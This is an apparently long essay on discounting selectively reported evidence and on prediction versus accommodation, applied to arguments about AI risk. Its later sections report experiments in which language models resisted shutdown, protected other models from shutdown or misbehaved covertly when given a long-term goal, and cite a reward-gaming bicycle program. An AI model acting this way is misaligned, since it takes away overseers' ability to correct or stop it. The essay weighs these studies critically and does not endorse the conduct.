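But perhaps the author is an advocate who has room for five findings and reports only alarming ones whenever at least five exist. Then she learns only that at least five of the ten were alarming. The chance of that is 83% if the danger is high and 37% if it is low, so the ratio is 2.3 and she should put the probability of high danger at 69%.

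An advocate with unlimited room might report every alarming finding. If such an advocate reports five out of ten findings, the other five must have been reassuring. The probability of exactly five alarming findings out of ten is 20% whether the danger is high or low. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who started at 50% should stay there.

The size of the pool matters as much as the advocate's rule. The table gives the likelihood ratio of the same five findings for pools of different sizes, with the reader's new probability of high danger in brackets.

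| Findings in the pool | Advocate has room for five | Advocate reports every alarming finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 (88%) | 7.6 (88%) |
| 10 | 2.3 (69%) | 1 (50%) |
| 15 | 1.3 (56%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| 20 | 1.05 (51%) | 0.02 (2%) |

An advocate with twenty findings to choose from can nearly always find five alarming ones, so an essay limited to five gives the reader almost no evidence about the danger. But if he reported every alarming finding and there were only five, the other fifteen were reassuring, and his essay is strong evidence that the danger is low. To decide which case applies, the reader can ask whether the advocate had a reason to stop at five. A newspaper columnist does, but someone writing a long book on the subject probably doesn't.

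A reader seldom knows how many findings the author had to choose from. Suppose she thinks pools of five, ten and twenty are equally likely, and the author had room for five findings. She should average the probability of seeing five alarming findings across the three pool sizes, which gives 64% if the danger is high and 44% if it is low, a ratio of only 1.4. Averaging the three likelihood ratios instead gives 3.6, which is too high because it ignores that an advocate is much more likely to find five alarming findings in a large pool.

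### Weak cases and rival advocates

Treating an advocate's case as worthless would be an overcorrection, because good arguments are usually harder to find for false claims than for true ones. With ten findings to choose from, the advocate can fill his five spaces 83% of the time if the danger is high but only 37% of the time if it is low. If advocates could make an equally convincing case for anything, the ratio of these two chances would be 1, but readers would then have to ask why they find such cases convincing.

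For the same reason, a poor case from a capable advocate counts against his conclusion. Suppose there are ten findings in total, and he has room for five alarming ones but reports only three. Taken at face value, those three have a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and would raise a reader's confidence in his conclusion from 50% to 77%. But he would have reported more alarming findings if he could, so the other seven were reassuring. All ten together have a ratio of 0.2, which should lower her confidence to 16%. This inference holds only if he searched thoroughly and wanted to use every alarming finding he had room for, whereas a blogger who gives three examples may have stopped looking.

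A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong post defending people who start from a conclusion, noted that an advocate can't reliably move a reader toward his view if she knows his rule for choosing evidence. The example of the ten findings illustrates this. Before opening the essay, the reader has a 60% chance of seeing five alarming findings, which would raise her estimate to 69%. She has a 40% chance of seeing fewer, which should lower it to 21% on average. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average 50%, which is where she started. The advocate can therefore expect to gain only from readers who misjudge how he chose his evidence.

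The same discount applies to advocates of optimism. Five reassuring findings, taken at face value, would move the reader from 50% down to 12%. If the optimist had ten findings to choose from and room to report only five, they should move her only to 31%. If he had room for all ten and reported every reassuring one, the other five were not reassuring, and she should stay at 50%. Similarly, when a company publishes five safety tests that its model passed, the reader should ask how many tests it ran.

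A reader who hears both advocates can restore much of the weight she took away from the evidence. Suppose the pessimist reports five alarming findings from the pool of ten, and the optimist, who also has room for five, can find only three reassuring ones. She now knows that the other seven were alarming. The likelihood ratio rises from 2.3 to 5.1, and her probability of high danger rises from 69% to 84%.

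### What the evidence is for

Each of the ten findings was weak, so they were easy to collect whatever the truth was. Selection weakens a finding less when that finding would rarely occur if the danger were low. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour has a 30% chance of appearing in a test if the danger is high and a 0.1% chance if it is low. If someone ran a single test and saw it, that result is 300 times as likely if the danger is high. If an advocate looked through twenty tests for an example, the ratio falls to about 50, which is still strong evidence. If he looked through a thousand, it falls to 1.6. People have an enormous number of conversations with AI systems, so a strange transcript from ordinary use may come from a far larger pool than a strange result in a planned test.

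How much to discount the evidence also depends on the claim. In the essay on losing control of AI, nine of the dozen examples of misbehaving systems turned out to be accurate. One clear case would be enough to show that training sometimes gives a system goals its developers didn't intend, however the author found that case. But all nine could be accurate and still be poor evidence that training usually does this, or that it will in stronger systems. An author can move from the first claim to the second without noticing. A critic can also confuse the two, by dismissing the first because the examples don't support the second.

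People can also misuse the idea of filtered evidence to dismiss facts they dislike. Yudkowsky points out that someone annoyed by a contrary argument usually knows the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to infer that their side has further evidence they haven't heard, so the advocate's facts should still count. The discount is mainly for people who are new to a subject and have heard only one side.

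### When advocates reveal everything

Under some conditions an advocate will disclose even the evidence against him. Suppose an AI company gives its new model a safety test with a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and everyone knows that the company has a result and could prove what it was. If the company is silent, readers might assume an average score of 3, so a company with a 4 or 5 would publish. Readers would then take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a company with a 3 would publish as well. That would leave only 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a company with a 2 would publish too. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only a company with a 1 has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

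In this example scepticism is enough without a rival. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reached a similar conclusion for decision makers who think strategically and know the relevant variables and what the parties want. If a decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is generally not enough to bring out the truth, though it helps more when their interests are strongly opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, explain that the condition for full disclosure in Milgrom and Roberts's model is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

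The AI debate partly meets this condition. Pessimists will publicise failed safety tests, and optimists will publicise passed ones. Neither group may want to publicise evidence that AI is too weak to be very dangerous or very profitable, but critics of both will. Courts also rely on opposing sides to bring out the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that with two boxes, two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but he warns that real problems often have many sides.

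A rival can't reveal evidence it doesn't have. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company reveals how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal it, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals it, that company sells to 20% and its rival to 40%. Whatever the other does, each company sells more by staying silent, so neither reveals anything, even though both would sell more if they agreed to. If each could also test and report on the other's drug, both drugs' effectiveness could be fully disclosed.

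Unreleased AI models are a similar case, since a competitor that would gain by exposing a dangerous model may be unable to test it. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. This is doubtful in any public debate, especially now that AI systems can produce vast amounts of text.

Unravelling can also fail because readers don't know what could have been disclosed. In Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* (2006), an expert knows how many arguments there are on each side, but the person being advised doesn't. Some experts are honest and reveal everything. Others want the person to make a particular choice, and they can hide arguments but can't invent them. Dziuda's example is a financial adviser whose client doesn't know that some investments have tax advantages or are hard to sell, and so can't notice when the adviser leaves this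 out.

In this model, a biased expert reveals all the arguments for his side and usually some against it, because an honest expert would rarely have evidence on only one side. Dziuda mentions an advertisement in which the advertiser admitted that the database program dBase IV cost more than competing products and handled errors less well. A sensible client who knows which way the expert might be biased can't tell from such concessions how many other objections he is hiding. Unless the report is very balanced, the client therefore ignores them and judges by the number of arguments for the expert's side. If this is right, a short list of limitations in an essay on AI is weak evidence that its author is impartial. Dziuda also found that a biased expert exaggerates more when the client expects honesty.

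Dziuda shows that a client may learn more from an expert who has seen less of the evidence, if she can better estimate how much he has seen. An AI company knows far more about its model than an outside tester does. But if the tester publishes a list of twenty planned tests and all twenty results, a reader can count the failures, which she can't do if the company publishes five favourable results without saying how many tests it ran.

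### How much bias there is to discount

A reader who knows how an advocate selected the evidence can use the models to work out how to discount it. Researchers have compared large numbers of medical trials with and without industry funding to find out how much interested parties distort evidence in practice. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier Cochrane review of 48 papers, which found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely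 to conclude that a treatment was beneficial.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry, and in 80% of 106 trials that combined industry funding with other sources. If sole industry funding caused the whole gap, about 12 of every 92 favourable results, or 13%, would not have been favourable with mixed funding.

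That figure could be too low, because trials with mixed funding still had industry money and may share some of the bias. It could also be too high, because companies may choose to pay alone for the trials they are most confident about, in which case some of the gap reflects better products rather than worse research. Either way, a funding source that makes favourable results somewhat more common is a reason to have less confidence in a result but not to discard it.

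This carries over best to an AI company's tests of its own models, because the company chooses the test, runs it and decides how to report it. Similar research on AI would compare companies' results with those of outsiders testing the same models. It carries over less well to arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Medical researchers can compare thousands of trials and follow what happens to patients, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes and non-catastrophes to use in measuring optimists' or pessimists' bias.

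### How much people discount

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people discount selected evidence enough. They had 414 students in New York play a game with a red urn and a yellow urn. The letter A, the best one for persuading someone that the urn was red, was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. One player, the sender, knew which urn was being used and saw a number of balls drawn from it. The sender could show the other player, the receiver, one ball in some versions and up to three in others. Senders earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accuracy. Both knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

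When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had chosen the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%, which was still too high. Fifty balls from either urn will almost certainly include an A, so if every sender showed the best ball available, the right answer would be about 50%. A minority of senders held back misleading balls when the urn was yellow, which made an A slightly more informative. Allowing for this, the experiment's regression estimates imply that the best answer was about 55%, so receivers lowered their estimate by about two-thirds as much as they should have.

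Selection sometimes left a careful receiver better informed. When senders showed three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal receiver's guess was 0.73 if they had only those three, 0.82 if they chose from ten, and 0.39 if they chose from fifty. With ten balls, a sender has a 90% chance of having at least three As if the urn is red but only a 7% chance if it is yellow, so showing three As is still strong evidence for red. With fifty, a sender would usually have at least three As from either urn.

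Readers of AI arguments probably discount selection less well than these receivers did. The receivers knew the number of balls, played thirty rounds, and saw the right answer after each one. The results come from the last fifteen rounds, after they had practised. The reader of an essay doesn't know how many examples the author rejected, and she may never find out whether the essay misled her. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that without repeated feedback, many people aren't sceptical enough when others withhold information. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything missing, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

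Farina and colleagues also doubt that requiring a fixed amount of disclosure would do much to reduce selection, because senders with many balls already showed nearly as many as they were allowed. Similarly, a law requiring each AI company to publish three safety tests would achieve little if the company could run fifty and choose which three to publish.

People seem to respond differently when someone attacks the source's motives. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 American adults unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, such as that an ingredient in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Each claim was attributed to a named researcher, and some came with a sentence criticising the study or the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor"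 to "strongly oppose". The table shows how far each kind of criticism moved the average rating towards opposition.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
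| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant. Learning that a researcher had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer damaged participants' opinion of the claim about as much as learning that he had made up data for the study behind it. Yet fabrication can make a study worthless as evidence, while in the medical trials funding made favourable results only somewhat more common. The participants may have reacted too strongly to the financial interest or too weakly to the fabrication. The experiment can't show which, and Barnes and colleagues took no position on how people should have reacted.

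The last two rows are also odd because a researcher's sloppiness hardly affected the ratings, even though a sloppy researcher is more likely to have made a mistake the reader can't see. People in the AI debate may make the same error if they spend a lot of time on whether an author is paid to be optimistic or attached to a frightening conclusion, and little on whether the author is careful.

The experiment resembles the situation of a newcomer who sees an expert's warning or reassurance about AI alongside a remark about the expert's employer. It is less informative about people who already know the arguments, because Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose claims on which nobody would have a firm opinion. Even the newcomer can't calculate a discount from the remark alone, because she would also need to know how many findings the expert could have mentioned and how the expert chose among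 them.

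## Arguments fitted to a conclusion and then tested

A reader who can't find out how an author chose the evidence can sometimes wait for new evidence. If an argument implies something about AI systems that nobody has built yet, its author can't have picked the results of experiments on them. But authors already know most of the facts they write about, and may have shaped their arguments to fit those facts. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, and distinguish it from predicting facts not yet known.

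Whether a fact was known before a theory is only a rough guide to whether the theorist designed the theory to fit it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, therefore distinguishes prediction from accommodation by design rather than by date. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but he seems not to have used it in building general relativity, so it counts as a prediction on Dellsén's definition.

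### Does it matter which came first?

One answer is that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the fact came first, because whether a fact supports a theory is a matter of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained that predictions seem special because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, and that reason adds to the support. If the hypothesis was just a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

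At the other extreme, Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory can't support it at all, because they could not have refuted it. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates a class's average test score. The teacher's claim about the average is built entirely from the scores, yet the scores establish it. The teacher was bound to find an average that fitted the scores, but a false average would not have fitted them. Dellsén adds that on Giere's view, a theory that had predicted many results would lose all its support once someone adjusted it to fit one more.

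Many philosophers take a position in between. They think a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more likely to be true, but they disagree about what that is.

Patrick Maher thinks successful predictions are evidence that the predictor has a reliable method. In his thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, records them, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another person writes the same list of 100 results before anyone has tossed the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if only one person in a billion billion could foresee coin tosses, foresight would be a much better explanation than luck.

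Roger White (2003) similarly compares a theorist aiming at the truth to an archer aiming at a target. A theory's fit with a fact is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories is reliable, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit that fact. White thinks this evidence is useful even to someone who has seen everything the theorist saw, since nobody can tell exactly how reliable their own methods are. It is especially useful to the reader of an essay on AI, who has to take some of the author's judgements on trust.

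But Marc Lange pointed out that the effect disappears if the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Anyone can see that pattern, so we would trust both people about equally on the next toss. A record of prediction helps most when the reader can't judge the theory herself.

John Worrall denies that timing matters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which it does. He asks instead whether the theorist needed the fact to fill in something the theory had left open. For example, the theory that light is a wave doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands will then fit the completed theory, but they support it only if there is independent reason to think light is a wave.

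Worrall's other example is that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. If the earth orbits the sun, we should expect this whenever one planet overtakes another. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre, as Ptolemy did, had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to match what they saw. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory more than Ptolemy's, even though both men already knew about it.

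Dellsén, by contrast, identifies an advantage in fitting a theory to existing data. A scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to make the experiment confirm it, but nobody can have doctored data to support a theory that came later.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Overfitting means matching the data so closely that one also matches the errors in them.

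Suppose a gardener measures a seedling once a week and gets 3, 3, 7 and 7 centimetres. The plant is actually growing by 2 centimetres a week, from 2 to 8, so each reading is off by 1 centimetre. She fits a straight line and a cubic curve to the readings. The line has two parameters, or numbers she can adjust to match the data, which are its starting height and its slope. The cubic has four, enough to pass exactly through any four readings.

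| Week | Reading (cm) | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 5 (not used in fitting) | 11 | 9 | −5 |

The curve fits the first four readings perfectly but then predicts a height of 5 centimetres below ground. The line is a less exact fit, but its prediction for week 5 is only 2 centimetres out.

The gardener could have preferred the line before week 5 by penalising each formula for its parameters. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well a formula will predict new data:

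score = log P(data | best version of the formula) − number of adjustable parameters

If her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the line scores higher than the curve (−3.6 against −4, ignoring a constant shared by both), even though it fits the data less closely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two invented scientists. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If we can calculate both theories' scores, we don't need to know who predicted what. Otherwise, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit. An exact fit isn't always a bad sign, though. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model matches noisy data exactly and still does well on new data.

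Nobody can calculate such a score for an essay, but essays have adjustable parts too. An author can use a word such as "goal" in several senses, leave out the date for a predicted event, add exceptions, or suppose that an AI system is hiding its goals. If four expressions in a claim could each mean two things, the claim has 16 possible versions. If each version had an independent 10% chance of matching a new finding by luck, the chance that at least one would match is 81%. Real versions would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader should still ask which version the author committed to before the finding.

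An author who starts from a conclusion can adjust the same parts until the premises lead to it. Reaching the conclusion is then no more impressive than the curve's fit to the first four readings. But the premises may still be true, and they may have consequences the author never considered.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In their November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact".

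They also object to how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a model's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that explanation isn't plausible without specific evidence.

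The charge isn't entirely consistent. Barnett and colleagues also say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory made a prediction that failed. Their complaint makes more sense if it is aimed at the theory's defenders, who may be changing its adjustable parts whenever a prediction fails.

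A LessWrong user, S.K., answered the essay line by line. On the missing plots, S.K. replied that no present model could survive without people or take over, so one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. This is a good reply if the theory was always about systems that could succeed. But if weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, their good behaviour is not evidence for or against it. Advocates who count misbehaviour in weak systems as support for the theory must also count good behaviour in the same tests as evidence against it.

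Both sides can adjust what "alien" means. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues say that all six are human failings. S.K. points to some models' strange fixations, which hardly any person shares. Without an agreed test for what counts as alien, these examples can't settle much.

Commenters on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made two further replies. The first was that logical arguments are evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Logical arguments do count as evidence, but premises about what training does to a system are claims about the world, and experiments can count against them. The second was that an AI system's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish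 aims would also be a threat. This may well be a better argument than the book's, but it is less specific, so more results would fit it.

Another commenter there thought risk theorists had received too much credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their instructions. In 1998, researchers reported that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its target but not penalised for moving away. That was before Yudkowsky first wrote about making AI friendly, so a writer who later predicted such behaviour may have already known about it from existing research.

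### The prediction that AI would resist shutdown

A better candidate for a prediction is an argument that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 and 2012, according to Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. These risk theorists argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to avoid being shut down. Nobody had a general-purpose language model to test this on at the time.

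Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, in which thirteen leading models learned partway through a routine task that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. The strongest instruction reduced the third model's rate to 2%.

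In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind examined why one model resisted shutdown in the same kind of test. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task. The resistance vanished when the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

Later findings conflict. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never used sabotage to preserve themselves once the team removed prompt language stressing the importance of the goal, and that businesses' prompts hardly ever contain such language. But a University of California team saw models act to protect other models from shutdown even when their prompts had no such language. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour, found that an explicit long-term goal was the main cause of such behaviour. Four models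 given one misbehaved 74% to 81% of the time.

Another Fortune (2026) article mentions a different explanation, that models have picked up, from text written by people, an instinct to protect others. The table compares what we would expect under each explanation.

| Finding | The model reasons from its goal | The model copies people | The instructions were unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance rises when the prompt stresses a goal | Expected | Possible | Expected |
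| Resistance nearly stops when the prompt puts shutdown first | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Models protect other models without such prompts | Surprising, unless the others help with the task | Expected | Surprising |

Part of the prediction was risky, because models might have accepted shutdown however much their task mattered. That would have counted against the idea that having a goal gives a system a reason to keep running. Instead, the behaviour depends heavily on goals, as Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning suggests. If a model resists only to finish its task, that also fits their argument better than a survival instinct would.

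But the argument could also have explained the opposite result. Thorstad points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify how the system will weigh them. An advocate can therefore say that a model resisted because it gave more weight to the task, or that it complied because it gave more weight to obedience. The experiments are evidence of much the same kind as the bands of sodium light. They fill in the weights for particular models but give only conditional support to the general theory.

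Thorstad also notes that this was a single study of one task in which no model could do serious harm, and that the results for most of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Dellsén's worry about predictions also applies here. Researchers who expect resistance can choose the wording of the prompts, and the wording made a large difference. Even honest researchers can influence the result this way, so tests by people who expect no resistance are particularly useful.

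### The prediction that training works

Barnett and colleagues made an optimistic prediction in the same essay: "You do get what you train for." They argue that evolution shapes behaviour only through genes, whereas AI training adjusts the whole network directly, so a system's behaviour should be closely and predictably related to what it learns from. They compare the system to a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong, and who will very probably come to think so too.

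Two months later, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) published a related experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good action and a bad one. For some of the scenarios, they had written documents about AI systems facing similar choices and added them to the training text of two versions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

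| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most passages about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is a success for the optimists. The model also behaved better in situations its training text hadn't covered, so it had learned more than how to answer in the ones the text described. The advantage remained after the kind of further training that companies use to make models safe and helpful. After that training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

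The results for the stories of bad behaviour fit the prediction less well. The stories made no difference in the other scenarios, and after the further training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. That may be right, but nobody would have derived it from "You do get what you train for", so an optimist who adopts it is accommodating the result.

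Yudkowsky and Soares could also explain the success. The scenarios measured which of two written answers a small model would pick for an AI assistant, whereas their book's claim is about what a much more capable system will want once it has power. They already regard trained friendliness as weak evidence of that, so they could easily have explained either 6% or 40%.

The optimists' slogan is also adjustable, because "what you train for" could mean what the developers reward or what they intend. The bicycle program did exactly what its designers had rewarded, which was not what they wanted. Someone who switches between the two meanings can count almost any behaviour as a success. If the phrase means what the developers reward, the slogan could be true of a very dangerous system.

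The experiment also makes the success of the shutdown prediction harder to interpret. Removing most text about AI reduced how often the model chose badly, so people who write about dangerous AI may be helping to cause the behaviour they describe. A model that resists shutdown today has probably read that machines will do so. If it is copying what it read, it could still be dangerous, but its behaviour is poor evidence that any capable system with a goal would resist shutdown. Researchers could test this by repeating the shutdown experiments on a capable model that had never read such predictions.

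### A test the author could have failed

In December 2024, forum user freedomandutility (2024) asked in *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed* for predictions that had come true. One answer was the prediction that people would choose to let AI "out of the box" instead of keeping it isolated. Such a list can't show how good the theorists' record is, because the user didn't also ask for predictions that failed or were too vague to test.

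A reader can give full weight to a prediction committed to in advance, even if she distrusts its author. Suppose the essay on losing control of AI implies that a new experiment has an 80% chance of producing a certain result if the essay's argument is sound, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of that result is 4. That ratio depends on the argument and the experiment, and it would be the same even if the author had invented the argument last spring to defend a conviction held for ten years.

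| Probability that the argument is sound | Before the test | After one success | After two independent successes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who hasn't seen the interview | 60% | 86% | 96% | 27% |
| Reader who has seen it | 40% | 73% | 91% | 14% |

The interview about the author's long certainty still affects where the second reader starts, but success in a test the author could have failed supports the argument regardless of its origin. After two successes, the gap between the readers has shrunk from 20 points to about 5. If the author would have claimed success whatever the result, the ratio would be 1, and the readers would stay at 60% and 40%.

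Unlike this one, most tests bear on only part of an argument. The shutdown experiments test whether systems with goals resist correction, and the training experiment tests whether developers can shape how a system behaves. Neither shows whether people could permanently lose control. A test would be more useful if the two sides expected different results. For instance, pessimists could predict that more capable models will resist shutdown more often, even with clear instructions and no emphasis on a goal, while optimists could predict that they will resist less often. If both sides recorded their predictions before the next models came out, at least one would have to explain why its prediction failed.

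## When the suspect belief is your own

A reader's own view of AI has a history too. Suppose the reader of the essay on losing control of AI was already inclined to agree with it, and now wonders why. She began to worry about AI in her second year at university, when her housemates did. A school friend, just as clever, went to work for a software company and thinks the worry is silly. They have read mostly the same arguments, and she suspects that if she had lived in a different house, she would agree with him.

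She can assess an author's judgement and decide how far to trust it. This is harder to do with her own, because she has to use the same judgement she is assessing.

### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He came to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. Later he noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction and Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

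Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) calls a factor irrelevant if it influenced someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Upbringing, friends and employers often influence beliefs in this way. Learning of such an influence sometimes undermines a belief, as when someone discovers that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. But if such influences always undermined a belief, hardly anyone could reasonably hold an opinion about politics or religion.

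One response is that a belief's history isn't what makes it suspect. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory also justifies the belief. "You just believe that because" is therefore a criticism only when the cause isn't also a reason. According to Vavova, White thinks that even then the worry comes from something else, such as the fact that intelligent people disagree. If so, our reader should think about why her school friend disagrees with her, not about her housemates. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, their beliefs would be suspect even though nobody disagreed.

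Another response, from Elga (2008) in *Lucky to be rational*, is that people should lose confidence in a belief when they learn that they may have reasoned in a way they themselves consider bad. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning while leaving them confident and relaxed. Elga says she should now trust her calculation much less, even if it happens to be correct. Similarly, if students at Oxford and Harvard share the same standards but give too much weight to the local experts, Cohen should lose confidence. But if each university teaches different standards and its students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks Cohen has no special reason for doubt and may reasonably conclude that he was lucky to attend the right university.

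Part of the AI debate may be like that. Someone trained in philosophy may accept a careful argument about systems nobody has built, while an engineer distrusts any claim she can't test. Both can meet their own standards and still disagree. On Elga's account, learning where those standards came from may unsettle them but shouldn't change their minds.

### Vavova's test

Vavova proposes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the evidence and arguments for it.

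In her main example, people watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video, and that everyone who saw them believed what the cues suggested. The participant can't reply, "Pet therapy works and I believe it does, so luckily I wasn't in that half." That answer uses the belief in question to prove that she formed it properly. An experimenter could say the same words about herself without fault, because she has no reason to think anyone manipulated her.

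Vavova doesn't say how far the participant should revise, but we can calculate it with invented figures. Suppose she initially gave the therapy a 50% chance of working, and an unmanipulated reader would find the data convincing 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Being convinced would justify a probability of 90% for that reader. Someone who saw cues in favour of the therapy would be convinced whether or not it works. If there is a 50% chance that the participant saw them, she had a 95% chance of being convinced if the therapy works and a 55% chance if it doesn't. Her new odds that it works are 95 to 55, a probability of about 63%.

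| Chance that something would have convinced her whatever the data showed | Probability that the therapy works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

The figure of 63% is below the midpoint between 90% and 50% because her conviction is a sign that she saw the cues. Everyone who saw them was convinced, but only some of those who didn't would be. At worst she returns to where she started, since this kind of influence can weaken the support for her belief but isn't evidence that the belief is false.

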